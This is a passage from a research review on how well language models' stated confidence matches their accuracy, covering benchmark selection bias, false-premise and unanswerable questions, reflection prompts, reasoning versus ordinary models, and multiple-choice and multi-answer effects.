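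This kind of selection can make a calibrated model look overconfident. For example, a model might have a 90% chance of answering each question correctly in one half of the candidate set and a 50% chance in the other half. If it cannot tell the two kinds apart and states 70% confidence every time, it is calibrated. If the dataset keeps only questions that the model gets wrong at least once in four attempts, an easier question is included with probability $1 - 0.9^4 = 0.34$ and a harder one with probability $1 - 0.5^4 = 0.94$. Most of the remaining questions are then harder ones, so accuracy on new attempts falls to 61% while stated confidence stays at 70%.

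| Questions | Accuracy | ECE at 70% confidence | ECE at 60% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| All candidates | 70% | 0.00 | 0.10 |
| Those that pass the filter | 61% | 0.09 | 0.01 |

A reflection prompt that lowered every stated confidence from 70% to 60% would seem to correct the model's overconfidence on the filtered questions, but it would create an error of ten percentage points on the full range of questions. The filter has a stronger effect if the model always gives the same answer to a given question, because it then removes every question the model answers correctly. HotpotQA has a similar bias, since its development and test sets contain only questions labelled hard.

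The effect should be weaker for models unlike those used to choose the questions, but it may not disappear, because different models may lack the same obscure facts. Wei and colleagues tested Claude models for this reason and found that they also did poorly. Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered 28.9% of the questions correctly and declined to answer 35.0%.

Selection probably doesn't explain all the overconfidence on SimpleQA. Wei and colleagues also asked each question 100 times and compared how often a model gave its most common answer with how often that answer was right. For OpenAI's o1-preview, these rates were roughly equal, but its stated confidence on the same questions was too high. The model's repeated answers therefore contained information about difficulty that its stated confidence did not fully reflect. A good reflection prompt might bring some of that information into the stated confidence,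 which would raise $\beta$ instead of only lowering $\bar c$. To show this, a researcher would need to test the prompt on easy questions as well as on those that earlier models failed.

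## False premises and unanswerable questions

Each SimpleQA question has one right answer, however hard it is, but some questions have none because they rest on a false premise. For example, any explanation of why Einstein won the Nobel Prize for relativity is wrong, because he won it mainly for his work on the photoelectric effect. A model can write a fluent explanation and check each step without questioning the premise, so prompting it to reflect on its answer may not reveal the mistake in the question.

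*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) collects 20 datasets with more than 35,000 questions that a model should not answer directly. The Einstein question belongs to its false-premise group of questions based on an untrue statement. Another group has unknown answers, such as whether there is life in the Andromeda galaxy, and would stay unanswerable however much detail the user added. Underspecified questions become answerable once the user supplies what is missing, as when a dog owner asks how much prednisone to give at 5 mg per kilogram without mentioning the dog's weight. It also covers questions whose answers may have changed since training, questions of opinion, and questions whose intent is unclear.

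Unlike questions with false premises, the unknowable questions in ConfidenceBench have correct answers that a model could guess, such as the colour of a kiosk in Madrid. They also look unknowable, and the stronger models lowered their confidence on them to about 25%. A false premise is harder to notice because the question can look ordinary.

### Whether a correction counts as right

Suppose a model replies with 95% confidence that Einstein's prize was not for relativity. This is the best possible reply, but a grader looking for a direct answer would mark it wrong and count the 95% as severe overconfidence. If the model instead replies "I don't know" with 5% confidence, and the grader counts declining as right, the reply gets a Brier score of 0.9025, as if the model were badly underconfident. The 5% may refer to the chance of answering the question correctly, while the grader recorded whether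 declining was right.

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Examining LLMs' Uncertainty Expression Towards Questions Outside Parametric Knowledge*, asked 12 models both answerable questions and unanswerable ones, which involved invented concepts or false premises. They identified refusals by keyword search and asked the models to rate their confidence from 0 to 10. The best model, an early GPT-4, refused 65.1% of the unanswerable questions and 12.1% of the answerable ones. The researchers expected an honest model to refuse the unanswerable questions or express high uncertainty, so their scale does not account for a model that correctly objects to a premise and is confident in its objection.

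Kirichenko and colleagues count any reply that avoids a direct answer as an abstention, including one that points out a problem with the question. A small Llama model grades the replies, and it agreed with human labels on 88% of a sample. It checks only whether the reply is an abstention, so a model can get credit for pointing out the wrong problem.

It would be clearer to ask for two probabilities. Let $s$ be the chance that the premise is sound, and $r$ the chance that the answer is right if the premise is sound. If an answer that accepts a false premise always counts as wrong, then

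$$P(\text{answer is right}) = s \times r.$$

If a model assigns a 30% chance that a question's premise is true ($s$) and a 95% chance that its reasoning is correct given that premise ($r$), its stated confidence should be about 29%, the product of the two. A stated confidence of 95% reflects only $r$. Rechecking the reasoning can correct $r$ but not $s$, because correcting $s$ requires the model to question the premise.

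### How a mixed dataset hides the problem

Suppose a quarter of the questions in a dataset have false premises, and a reply to one of these counts as right if it corrects the premise. A model states 90% confidence every time. It is right on 90% of the sound questions and 10% of the others, so its overall accuracy is

$$0.75 \times 0.9 + 0.25 \times 0.1 = 0.70,$$

and its ECE is 0.20. One reflection prompt lowers every confidence to 70%. Another lowers confidence only on the false-premise questions, to 10%. Neither changes an answer.

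| | ECE, all questions | Gap, sound questions | Gap, false premises | Brier | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No reflection | 0.20 | 0 | +80 points | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| All confidence lowered to 70% | 0 | −20 points | +60 points | 0.21 | 0.50 |
| Only false premises lowered, to 10% | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.09 | 0.86 |

Both prompts bring overall ECE to zero. After the first prompt, however, the model is still 60 points overconfident on questions with false premises and has become 20 points underconfident on sound questions. The average calibration error of the two groups, weighted by their number of questions, rises from 0.20 to 0.30.

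The result also depends on the share of questions that have false premises. If that share is $f$, accuracy is $0.9 - 0.8f$. On a benchmark where half the questions have false premises, accuracy is 50%, so a prompt that lowered all confidence to 50% would look ideal. For users who include a false premise in only 5% of their questions, accuracy is 86%, and the same prompt would make the model 36 points underconfident.

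Griot, Hemptinne and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models lack essential metacognition for reliable medical reasoning*, introduced MetaMedQA, a multiple-choice medical test that includes questions with no correct option and questions that cannot be answered. All twelve models they tested had trouble recognizing the limits of their knowledge. *Medical LLM Metacognition Is Multidimensional* repeated the test in May 2026 with newer models. GPT-5.5 had an ECE of only 0.062 over all 1,373 questions, with 84.9% accuracy and 91.2% average confidence. Despite this low ECE, it recognized only 67.8% of the questions whose correct option was missing and 56.2% of the unanswerable ones.

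### Correctness and answerability as two axes

A model can fail by giving a wrong answer to a sound question or by answering a question that has no answer. *Two Axes of LLM Abstention* (Wagner, July 2026) tested whether one confidence score can detect both failures. It used five small, older models from the Gemma, Qwen and Llama families, with 2 to 14 billion parameters.

The first dataset was SelfAware, which combines ordinary questions with unanswerable ones, many of them philosophical. Most models answered 150 of each. Wagner compared the token probabilities of the model's answer with the model's hidden states, which are its internal activations, taken at the end of the prompt before any answer. For each of these two sources, Wagner trained one simple classifier to separate right answers from wrong ones and another to separate answerable questions from unanswerable ones. The table gives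 the range of AUROC over the five models.

| Source | Right or wrong answer | Answerable or unanswerable question |
|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities of the answer | 0.64–0.84 | 0.54–0.67 |
| Hidden states before the answer | 0.59–0.88 | 0.97–0.99 |

Token probabilities gave a fair indication of whether an answer was right but little indication of whether the question had an answer. In Gemma, average confidence on a standardized scale was 0.77 for right answers, −0.23 for wrong ones and −0.05 for replies to unanswerable questions, so the model was about as confident on unanswerable questions as on ordinary questions it got wrong. The score from the hidden states separated out the unanswerable questions but barely distinguished right answers from wrong ones. It averaged 0.90 for right answers, 0.86 for wrong ones and −0.90 for replies to unanswerable questions.

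This second pattern could have come from the training labels, which put correctly and incorrectly answered questions in the same "answerable" class. Wagner therefore retrained the classifier without the incorrectly answered questions. The new classifier still grouped them with the answerable questions, separating them from the unanswerable ones with an AUROC of 0.97 or 0.98.

SelfAware's answerable and unanswerable questions come from different sources, which makes the near-perfect scores less impressive. A classifier based only on which words a question contained, with no language model, reached an AUROC of 0.87. Models that seem to know which questions are answerable may therefore be largely recognizing a style of question. *When Robots Should Say "I Don't Know"* (2025) found the same weakness in questions about a robot's surroundings, where classifiers given only the question matched fine-tuned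 models that were also shown the scene. On datasets like these, a reflection prompt could improve results just by making a model more likely to treat philosophically worded questions as unanswerable.

On SelfAware, Wagner asked the models directly whether they could answer each question correctly, a form of P(IK). The AUROC for distinguishing answerable from unanswerable questions was 0.88 for Gemma and 0.81 for Llama, but at most 0.66 for the three Qwen models.

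Gemma also did well when the problem was visible in the question. Its ordinary token confidence separated factual questions about real countries from those about invented ones with an AUROC of 0.90, because the made-up names lowered its confidence. This cue is missing when a question makes a false claim about a real thing.

### Real questions with false premises

CREPE's questions all come from a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations, so the questions with false premises are worded much like the rest. About a quarter of the questions have a false premise. Wagner used 500 with a false premise and 500 without. On these, the classifier that saw only words reached just 0.59. The models' own judgments also had a poor AUROC for detecting false premises.

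| Signal | Gemma 2B | Qwen 3B | Qwen 7B | Llama 8B | Qwen 14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities, trained classifier | 0.50 | 0.54 | 0.50 | 0.53 | 0.58 |
| P(IK), before the answer | 0.66 | 0.59 | 0.60 | 0.63 | 0.54 |
| P(True), after the answer | 0.54 | 0.58 | 0.55 | 0.54 | 0.55 |
| Direct question about the premise | 0.66 | 0.43 | 0.64 | 0.65 | 0.67 |
| Hidden states, trained on SelfAware | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.70 |
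| Hidden states, trained on CREPE | 0.70 | 0.69 | 0.71 | 0.73 | 0.71 |

P(True) is the closest of these to a reflection prompt, since the model judges an answer it has already given. It was only slightly better than chance for every model. On ordinary trivia, a model that reviews its answers can at least rank right ones above wrong ones. But when a question has a false premise, the answer may follow sensibly from that premise, so judging the answer reveals little about the question.

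Asking whether the question rested on a false premise worked better, except with the 3-billion-parameter Qwen model, which rated nearly every question as sound. The 7-billion-parameter model also overestimated soundness. On average, it gave sound questions a 0.93 probability of being sound and false-premise questions 0.84. Wagner reports no calibration error for these judgments, but the averages imply overconfidence. Half of the questions were sound and the model's overall average was about 0.885, so it overstated the chance of a sound premise by about 38 percentage points.

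Wagner concludes that the models' hidden states contain more information about false premises than any of their outputs do. The evidence is weaker than the table first suggests, because the classifiers in the last row were trained on labelled CREPE questions, while the direct question involved no such training. Classifiers trained only on SelfAware are a fairer comparison, and in four of the five models they scored within 0.03 of the direct question. The hidden states may therefore contain little more information about false premises than the models' answers to the direct question.

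### Telling the model to check the premise

A prompt can also tell the model to act on its doubts. In a pilot experiment, Wagner gave Llama 8B 120 false-premise and 120 sound questions from CREPE. With the standard prompt, which asked for an answer, the model never explicitly challenged a premise. When a second prompt told it to point out any false assumption instead of answering, it challenged 74% of the false premises but also 57% of the sound ones. It wrongly objected, for example, that "Neosporin is not an antibiotic". The 7-billion-parameter Qwen model challenged 76% of the false premises and 78% of the sound ones.

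In Wagner's account, the instruction lowered the model's threshold for objecting without giving it any new knowledge. The Qwen result fits this account exactly. Llama was somewhat more selective, since a difference of 17 points between two groups of 120 is unlikely to be chance (z ≈ 2.8). But its selectivity would still be of little use in practice, because if a quarter of users' questions had false premises, as in CREPE, only about 30% of its challenges would be justified.

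Suppose the model in the mixed-dataset example challenged premises at Llama's rates, and was equally likely to challenge a sound question whether or not it would have answered it correctly. Its accuracy on sound questions would drop from 90% to about 39%. Overall accuracy would fall from 70% to about 48%, even though the model would correct far more false premises than before. If it still stated 90% confidence, its ECE would more than double, from 0.20 to about 0.42.

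That estimate counts every challenge to a false premise as right, but many were not. Wagner automatically compared the models' objections with CREPE's reference corrections and confirmed a correct objection on only 47% of the false-premise questions for Llama and 61% for Qwen. Some of the remaining objections were confident mistakes, while others may have been right but worded in a way the comparison missed.

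Using the hidden states to decide which questions should get the second prompt worked better in the experiment. With 35% of questions selected this way, Llama challenged 42% of the false premises and 14% of the sound ones, compared with 26% and 20% when the same number were selected at random. Wagner describes the improvement as roughly a tripling of precision, but precision in the usual sense, the share of challenges that were justified, rose from 56% to 75% in this sample, where half the premises were false.

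Wagner also proposes separate thresholds for the two axes, so that a model replies only if the question seems answerable and the answer seems right. The thresholds had to limit replies to at most 15% of the unanswerable SelfAware questions and at most half of the questions the model would get wrong. With Llama, the two thresholds kept 75% of the right answers, while a threshold on answer confidence alone kept 31%. But the test included only 16 right answers, so these percentages represent 12 and 5 answers.

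Larger and newer models seem to make the opposite mistake of missing real flaws. *RPCBench* (2026) tested 11 models, including GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, on 400 matched pairs of requests for recommendations, where one version of each request had a flawed premise and the other was sound. The models noticed the flaw in 49.45% of the flawed versions and wrongly objected to 0.55% of the sound ones. The benchmark measures whether models object without being told to look for flaws, so it does not show whether such an instruction would bring back the false alarms.

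Some evidence suggests that an instruction can help. Kirichenko and colleagues wrote a system prompt (standing instructions that precede the user's question) describing situations in which a model should not answer. It increased abstention in both ordinary and reasoning models without significantly increasing the share of abstentions that were unwarranted. The result may be better partly because AbstentionBench includes many questions with missing information. Careful reading of the question is enough to detect that a dog's weight is missing, but rejecting a false claim about the world requires knowledge that the claim is false.

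### Reasoning can make abstention worse

Kirichenko and colleagues found that two reasoning models abstained less often than the ordinary models from which their developers had trained them. If careful reading were enough to find missing information, longer reasoning should have had the opposite effect. Abstention fell by 24% on average, and it fell even on mathematical and scientific questions, the areas in which reasoning models receive the most training. Giving one of the models more tokens to reason made it more accurate on answerable questions, but its abstention rate on unanswerable ones stayed the same or fell, depending on the dataset. The models often expressed doubt in their reasoning and then gave a definite answer, sometimes after inventing the missing facts.

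The way developers train these models may explain this. In ordinary reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, a right answer earns a reward of 1, and everything else earns 0. A guess with any chance of being right then has a higher expected reward than "I don't know". Arora, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully*, give abstention a reward $c$ between 0 and 1. If an answer has probability $p$ of being right, the model now does better to abstain whenever

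$$p < c.$$

They found that adding this reward to standard training was unreliable and could produce a model that always abstains, so they also changed the training objective. On math competition problems, their most cautious model gave wrong answers 8.9% of the time, compared with 79.1% after ordinary training, and lost only 3.1 points of accuracy. A reflection prompt has to overcome any tendency to guess left by training.

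Newer comparisons support the link between reasoning training and worse abstention. *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* (Tsvilodub, Höth and colleagues, 2026) tested six pairs of reasoning and ordinary models with 4 to 32 billion parameters, using a prompt that warned that information might be missing. The ordinary models were better at abstaining than at answering, and the reverse was true of the reasoning models. Part of this reversal could come from better answers instead of worse abstention, since reasoning training is meant to improve answers. The reasoning models also wrote at least as much on unanswerable questions as on answerable ones, although they typically identified the missing information within the first quarter of their reasoning.

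In *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) looked more closely at the reasoning itself. They gave five open reasoning models deliberately unsolvable mathematical problems, such as ones with an undefined operation. Although the prompt explicitly allowed "I don't know", the models abstained only 17% to 54% of the time in the main test. Some invented the missing details and solved the problem. Others kept reasoning without settling on an answer until they ran out of tokens. When the researchers interrupted this second group and demanded an answer, the models correctly abstained at some point in more than half of the cases.

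They conclude that the models recognize when a question is unanswerable but don't act on it. Part of their evidence is weak because they also asked the interrupted models to explain why the question was unanswerable, which reveals that it is. Their analysis of the models' activations doesn't have this flaw. By the end of the reasoning, classifiers trained on the activations could tell solvable from unsolvable problems with more than 80% accuracy in most models. If the models already have this information, a prompt that makes them use it before stating a confidence could help, whereas one that only asks for more reasoning might not.

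*When Robots Should Say "I Don't Know"* reports similar results for robots. Prompting models to think before answering slightly improved abstention in the smallest models and worsened it in those with 8 to 32 billion parameters.

### An audit of a model on consumer devices

False premises are a particular concern in small models that run on a phone or laptop, where no larger system checks the output. In *Confidently Wrong, Silently So*, Pandey, Pandey and Raghu (2026) audited the roughly 3-billion-parameter model that Apple makes available to app developers, using 110 questions with false premises and 150 ordinary control questions.

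The model declined or challenged the premise on 30.9% of the false-premise questions. On the other 69.1% (95% interval 60.0% to 77.3%), it gave a substantive answer with a stated confidence of at least 80, which the researchers call confident confabulation. It declined only 0.7% of the control questions, so its willingness to answer depended on the type of question. Three other small models had much lower confabulation rates, at 26.4% for Gemma, 12.7% for Llama and 7.3% for Ministral.

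The two outcomes for Apple's model add up to 100%, so it never answered a false-premise question with confidence below 80%. This fits its behavior on ordinary factual questions, where its stated confidence averaged 98.8% and its ECE was 0.70. Its confidence on those questions was no better than chance at separating right answers from wrong ones (AUROC 0.47). Pandey and colleagues did not calculate ECE or AUROC for the false-premise questions alone.

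Their grading rule would also be a poor test of a reflection prompt. A prompt that lowered every confidence from 99% to 79% would reduce confident confabulation to zero without correcting a single premise. For the same reason, the rule may make the other models look better than they are, because an answer that accepts the premise with 70% confidence does not count against them. The rule can also be too strict, since it detects challenges by matching set phrases. If a model confidently corrects a premise in unexpected words, the grader counts the correction as confident confabulation.

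Pandey and colleagues sampled five answers to each question and withheld a reply when the answers disagreed. On 76 false-premise questions, this reduced confident confabulation from 75.0% to 2.6%. But the method answered only 28.2% of ordinary factual questions, so part of its success with false premises probably comes from withholding most answers in general.

### Reflection prompts on false premises

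No published experiment seems to have tested whether a reflection prompt improves the calibration of stated confidence on false-premise questions. Wagner's study comes closest, but it measures discrimination and the rate of challenges, uses small models, and takes its self-assessments mainly from the probabilities of "yes" and "no" instead of a stated percentage. Any conclusion about reflection prompts is therefore an indirect inference.

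A prompt that asks the model to recheck its answer will probably do little for calibration on false premises. P(True) was close to chance on CREPE, and models often still give a definite answer after extra reasoning. A prompt that tells the model to question the premise should lower confidence more, but in small models much of that drop would also occur on sound questions. Newer models might be more selective, since they rarely object to sound requests in *RPCBench*.

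FalseQA, one of the datasets that Liu, Wang and colleagues used, would allow a direct test. It has 4,730 questions, half with false premises and half with sound ones written from the same templates, so the wording gives few clues about which premises are false. A researcher could keep the answers fixed, vary only the reflection prompt and report calibration separately for the two halves. A prompt that helps the model detect false premises would lower its confidence in answers that accept them and leave its confidence almost unchanged on the sound questions.

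## Factual recall, reasoning and the form of the answer

Recalled facts, like false premises, may be hard for a model to check. A model can check its solution to an equation by substituting it back in, but after naming the author of an obscure book, it can usually only rely on the same memory again. If so, reflection should improve the calibration of stated confidence more when the model derived its answer than when it recalled it.

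Suppose an answer has a chance $a$ of being right, and a check leads the model to object to a share $d$ of wrong answers and a share $f$ of right ones. If the model finds nothing to object to, the chance that its answer is right becomes

$$\frac{a(1-f)}{a(1-f)+(1-a)(1-d)}.$$

With $a = 0.6$, $d = 0.7$ and $f = 0.1$, an answer has an 82% chance of being right if the check raises no objection and an 18% chance if it does. If confidence depends only on the outcome of the check, AUROC is $\tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{2}(d-f)$, or 0.80. If the check only repeats what the model recalled the first time, it raises objections to right and wrong answers equally often, so $d = f$. AUROC is then 0.5, and the answer still has a 60% chance of being right whatever the outcome. Calibration gets worse if the model raises its stated confidence because of the repetition.

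### Second looks at recalled and derived answers

Some results fit the hypothesis. GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 gained more from a second look in mathematics than on trivia. Zong and colleagues found that self-critique helped slightly in mathematics but hurt on factual questions. The results on logic puzzles do not fit. These puzzles have steps to check, but Kale found that Claude's calibration on them got worse after it had answered.

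The results for the five open models in Kale's July paper are more direct evidence against the hypothesis. On average, asking for confidence after the answer instead of before it raised AUROC by 0.05 on factual questions, 0.04 on logic and 0.03 on mathematics. ECE also fell most on factual questions, though mainly because of one model, Mistral Nemo. Probes trained on the models' activations also did better after the answer than before it, with ECE about 0.05 lower on both factual and mathematical questions. Producing a recalled answer therefore seems to give a model some new information about whether the answer is right.

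Training can teach a model to use that information. The 30-billion-parameter model in *CALIBER* stated its confidence before and after answering trivia questions. Before answering, its confidence averaged 89.9% on the questions it got right and 88.5% on those it got wrong. After answering, the averages were 79.7% and 52.5%.

A prompt alone may not achieve this. *Calibrating Verbalized Confidence with Self-Generated Distractors* reports that models are more suggestible about claims on which they are less accurate. A model that is less accurate on a subject may therefore accept its own answer just because the prompt contains it.

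### One reflection prompt on six datasets

In *Thinking Out Loud*, Zeng, Xuan and colleagues tested the same kind of reflection prompt on several types of question. Their plain prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning, an answer and a percentage. The reflection version first asked only for an answer. A second turn showed the problem with its solution and told the model to reflect on them before stating its confidence.

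They used three ordinary models and five reasoning models. The table shows the average change in ECE from the plain prompt to the reflection prompt, so negative numbers are improvements.

| Questions | Form of answer | Ordinary models | Reasoning models | Models that improved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME, competition mathematics | Open | −0.29 | −0.04 | 6 of 8 |
| LiveBench, logic puzzles | Open | −0.06 | −0.02 | 5 of 8 |
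| GPQA-Diamond, graduate science | Options | 0.00 | +0.01 | 2 of 8 |
| SuperGPQA, graduate subjects | Options | −0.04 | +0.05 | 3 of 8 |
| SimpleQA, obscure facts | Open | −0.08 | +0.07 | 3 of 8 |
| FreshQA, facts, some with false premises | Open | −0.07 | −0.04 | 7 of 8 |

The division between recall and reasoning explains only part of this. Reflection helped most models in mathematics and logic, but it did little for graduate science questions, which also require reasoning. The two factual datasets gave opposite results for the reasoning models.

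On SimpleQA, all five reasoning models were less well calibrated after reflection. DeepSeek R1's ECE rose from 0.324 to 0.551. It answered about 30% of questions correctly, so if its accuracy stayed the same, reflection raised its average confidence from roughly 62% to 85%. We would expect this if the model treated repetition as confirmation. Mei and colleagues found that reviews improved R1's calibration on SimpleQA, but in their study R1's initial confidence was typically above 85%, which left less room for an increase.

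Zeng and colleagues suggest that false premises in FreshQA, or differences in difficulty, may explain why the two factual datasets disagree, but they do not report separate results for questions with false premises. Difficulty seems the more likely explanation, because small models are poor at detecting false premises when they review their own answers. The six smaller models answered only 5% to 7% of SimpleQA questions correctly, compared with 32% to 38% of FreshQA questions. However, a prompt that simply lowered confidence would have helped on both datasets, so reflection must have affected them differently, perhaps because the models were more easily swayed on the obscure facts in SimpleQA.

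In these comparisons, the models generated new answers under each prompt, and Zeng and colleagues do not report accuracy under the reflection prompt, so different answers could account for some of the changes. They also report only ECE for this comparison. Qwen2.5-32B's ECE on AIME fell from 0.752 to 0.289, but the model could have lowered its confidence mainly in its wrong answers or in all of its answers.

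### Reasoning models and ordinary models

If having steps to check improves calibration, reasoning models should be better calibrated than ordinary ones, at least on problems that need reasoning. Zeng and colleagues compared ordinary models with distilled models and models trained by reinforcement learning. These are the results with the plain prompt.

| Model | Type | AIME accuracy | AIME ECE | GPQA ECE | SimpleQA ECE | FreshQA ECE |
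|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | Ordinary | 9.7% | 0.752 | 0.411 | 0.623 | 0.438 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | Distilled | 65.7% | 0.240 | 0.217 | 0.702 | 0.483 |
| Skywork-32B | Distilled, then reinforcement | 51.3% | 0.183 | 0.174 | 0.624 | 0.442 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | Ordinary | 23.0% | 0.570 | 0.354 | 0.515 | 0.356 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Reinforcement | 68.0% | 0.136 | 0.082 | 0.324 | 0.299 |

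The reasoning models had much lower ECE than the ordinary models on AIME and GPQA. On the factual datasets, the distilled model was worse calibrated than the ordinary one, and reinforcement learning brought calibration roughly back to the ordinary model's level. The 14-billion-parameter models were similar, except that reinforcement learning recovered very little of the lost calibration. Only the much larger DeepSeek-R1 was clearly better calibrated on facts than its ordinary counterpart.

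Most of the improvement on AIME came from better answers. If the models were overconfident at every level, average confidence rose from about 85% for Qwen2.5-32B to 90% for the distilled model, while ECE fell by two-thirds. Under the same assumption, confidence hardly changed for the DeepSeek pair, at about 80% and 82%. AUROC rose from 0.695 to 0.813 and from 0.798 to 0.942, so the reasoning models' confidence also better distinguished correct answers from incorrect ones.

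Reasoning models also seldom declined factual questions. Qwen2.5-32B left 2,492 unanswered across SimpleQA and FreshQA, compared with 76 for the distilled model. ECE covers only attempted questions, so this difference favors Qwen2.5-32B. On the questions that only the distilled model attempted, it was right 3.7% of the time and had an ECE of 0.717. On the questions that both models attempted, its ECE was still higher, at 0.640 against 0.591 for Qwen2.5-32B, so answering more questions explains only part of its worse calibration.

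Yoon, Kim and colleagues (2025) reached a more favorable conclusion in *Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence*. They compared six reasoning models with ordinary counterparts, all with about 32 billion parameters, on 1,000 questions from each of six datasets. Two of the datasets, TriviaQA and NonambigQA, test factual knowledge. NonambigQA consists of unambiguous questions that people had typed into a search engine. The reasoning models were better calibrated on both, although their accuracy was similar and sometimes lower. For example, the reasoning model GLM-Z1 answered 57.0% of NonambigQA questions correctly, compared with 64.0% for the ordinary GLM-4, but it had a lower ECE (0.209 against 0.246) and a higher AUROC (0.721 against 0.643).

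They report that reasoning models did better on every calibration measure in 33 of 36 comparisons. That count is slightly too high because their appendix shows a fourth exception, in which the distilled Qwen model had a higher ECE on mathematics questions from MMLU-Pro. Six of the comparisons are also doubtful because the results for Qwen3 in thinking mode are identical in every column to those for QwQ, a different model. In separate tests with other ways of expressing confidence, Qwen3 did better in thinking mode on most measures.

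### Why the two studies disagree

Model size and training cannot fully explain the disagreement, because both studies compared R1-Distill-Qwen-32B with Qwen2.5-32B. The studies used different questions and had the models state their confidence in different ways. Zeng and colleagues asked for a percentage. Yoon and colleagues mainly used ten labelled ranges, such as "Highly likely" for 0.8 to 0.9, but also tried a bare number.

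| Dataset | Confidence scale | ECE, ordinary | ECE, distilled | AUROC, ordinary | AUROC, distilled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | Ten ranges | 0.129 | 0.042 | 0.769 | 0.782 |
| TriviaQA | Bare number | 0.195 | 0.184 | 0.735 | 0.806 |
| NonambigQA | Ten ranges | 0.297 | 0.195 | 0.720 | 0.749 |
| NonambigQA | Bare number | 0.374 | 0.380 | 0.672 | 0.770 |
| FreshQA | Percentage | 0.438 | 0.483 | 0.732 | 0.769 |
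| SimpleQA | Percentage | 0.623 | 0.702 | 0.615 | 0.611 |

When the models state their confidence as a bare number, the distilled model's advantage in ECE almost disappears, so much of the apparent disagreement between the studies comes from the confidence scale. The studies agree more on discrimination. The distilled model had the higher AUROC on every dataset except SimpleQA, where both models answered less than 8% of questions correctly. Reasoning therefore seems to help a model tell its correct recalled answers from its incorrect ones, unless the facts are very obscure.

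Both studies suggest that larger models benefit more from reasoning. Yoon and colleagues found that the calibration gap between reasoning and ordinary models widened with size, which fits DeepSeek-R1's good results on factual questions. The evidence on reinforcement learning is less consistent. Skywork-32B had a lower ECE than the distilled model on both factual datasets in one study and a slightly higher ECE on both in the other.

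### Considering other answers

Recalled answers seldom have steps to check, but a model can compare them with alternatives. In an example from Yoon and colleagues, a model is asked which Athenian reformer set up the Council of 500. It considers Solon, recalls that his council had 400 members, chooses Cleisthenes and rejects Pericles as too late. Its confidence falls when it mentions Pericles and rises again when it rejects him.

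The distilled model answered again with one part of its reasoning removed at a time, to test which parts matter. These are the results on TriviaQA.

| Part removed | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.042 | 0.782 |
| Assessment of its own confidence | 0.063 | 0.763 |
| Phrases such as "I think" and "maybe" | 0.109 | 0.837 |
| Alternatives and changes of mind | 0.161 | 0.734 |
| All reasoning | 0.150 | 0.689 |

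Removing the model's assessment of its own confidence made little difference, even though that is the part most like a typical reflection prompt. Removing the alternatives and changes of mind raised ECE to about the level with no reasoning at all. AUROC rose when phrases of doubt were removed, so the model could rank its answers without them. This helps with a question that Podolak and Verma left open, whether stated confidence merely repeats such phrases. The result for alternatives is harder to interpret, because GPT-4.1 removed them by rewriting the reasoning. In a printed example, the rewrite was also much shorter and lost most of the phrases of doubt.

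Yoon and colleagues found that ordinary models could learn this habit from a prompt with three examples of the distilled model's reasoning on other trivia questions. On NonambigQA, GLM-4's ECE fell from 0.338 to 0.126 and its AUROC rose from 0.573 to 0.715. Qwen2.5-32B's ECE fell less, from 0.309 to 0.269. Adding "Wait," to make reasoning models continue did not reliably improve calibration, so longer reasoning is not enough by itself. For recalled facts, asking the model which other answers are plausible will probably improve calibration more than asking it to think about its confidence.

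### When the prompt supplies the options

Listing possible answers changes both the model's task and what its stated confidence means. *Mind the Confidence Gap* (Chhikara, 2025) tested nine models on three sets of factual questions, first with open answers and then with the correct answer listed among wrong ones. Listing the options generally lowered ECE. Smaller models benefited most but remained poorly calibrated. The calibration of GPT-4o and GPT-4 Turbo became slightly worse on TriviaQA, which was easy for them. Chhikara also found persistent calibration failures, particularly on questions about people.

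Guessing alone could produce much of this pattern. If a model knows a share $k$ of the answers and guesses evenly among $m$ options on the rest, its accuracy is

$$k + \frac{1-k}{m}.$$

A model that knows 20% of the answers is right 20% of the time on open questions, ignoring lucky guesses, and 40% of the time when it can choose from four options. If it always states 80% confidence, the options reduce its ECE from 0.60 to 0.40, although it is no better at judging its answers. A model that knows 85% of the answers and always states 85% confidence is calibrated on open questions but about four points underconfident with four options. The slightly worse calibration on TriviaQA could have a similar cause, unless the options also changed the models' confidence.

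Multiple-choice options can also reveal that an answer is wrong. On the reasoning datasets, Yoon and colleagues found that ordinary models tended to state 95% confidence when the answer they had worked out was among the options. When it was missing, they chose the closest option and stated 85%. This raised their AUROC and explains the three cases in which an ordinary model had a higher AUROC than its reasoning counterpart. Open questions don't provide this clue. The clue may also leave reflection with less to add, which could be one reason reflection lowered ECE more often on AIME than on GPQA.

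Xu, Wang and colleagues report in *Self-Ensemble* that as the number of answer options grows, models become underconfident in right answers and overconfident in wrong ones. Results from questions with four options may therefore not apply to questions with ten.

### Questions with several correct answers

Considering alternatives can mislead a model when more than one answer is right. *Evaluating and Calibrating LLM Confidence on Questions with Multiple Correct Answers* (Wang, Ni and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of asking for an over-the-counter headache drug. Of 20 sampled replies, 18 are right, with 6 naming acetaminophen and 12 naming ibuprofen. A method that measures agreement gives acetaminophen a confidence of only 0.3, because 6 of the 20 replies name it. Agreement estimates how likely the model is to repeat an answer, which is a good guide to correctness only if there is one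 right answer.

To study this, the researchers built MACE, a set of 12,000 questions with one, two, four or six correct answers. Most of the questions test recall, and all use simple templates such as "Name one person who received {award} between {lower_year} and {upper_year}". Widening the range of years adds correct answers without changing the wording or the subject. The table gives results for Llama 3.1 70B, in percent.

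| Measure | One correct answer | Two | Four | Six |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 48.0 | 55.4 | 59.9 | 61.7 |
| Confidence stated with the answer | 94.8 | 94.7 | 93.1 | 92.3 |
| Confidence stated in a second turn | 63.6 | 60.9 | 56.1 | 54.4 |
| Agreement among sampled answers | 51.3 | 48.9 | 40.2 | 35.9 |

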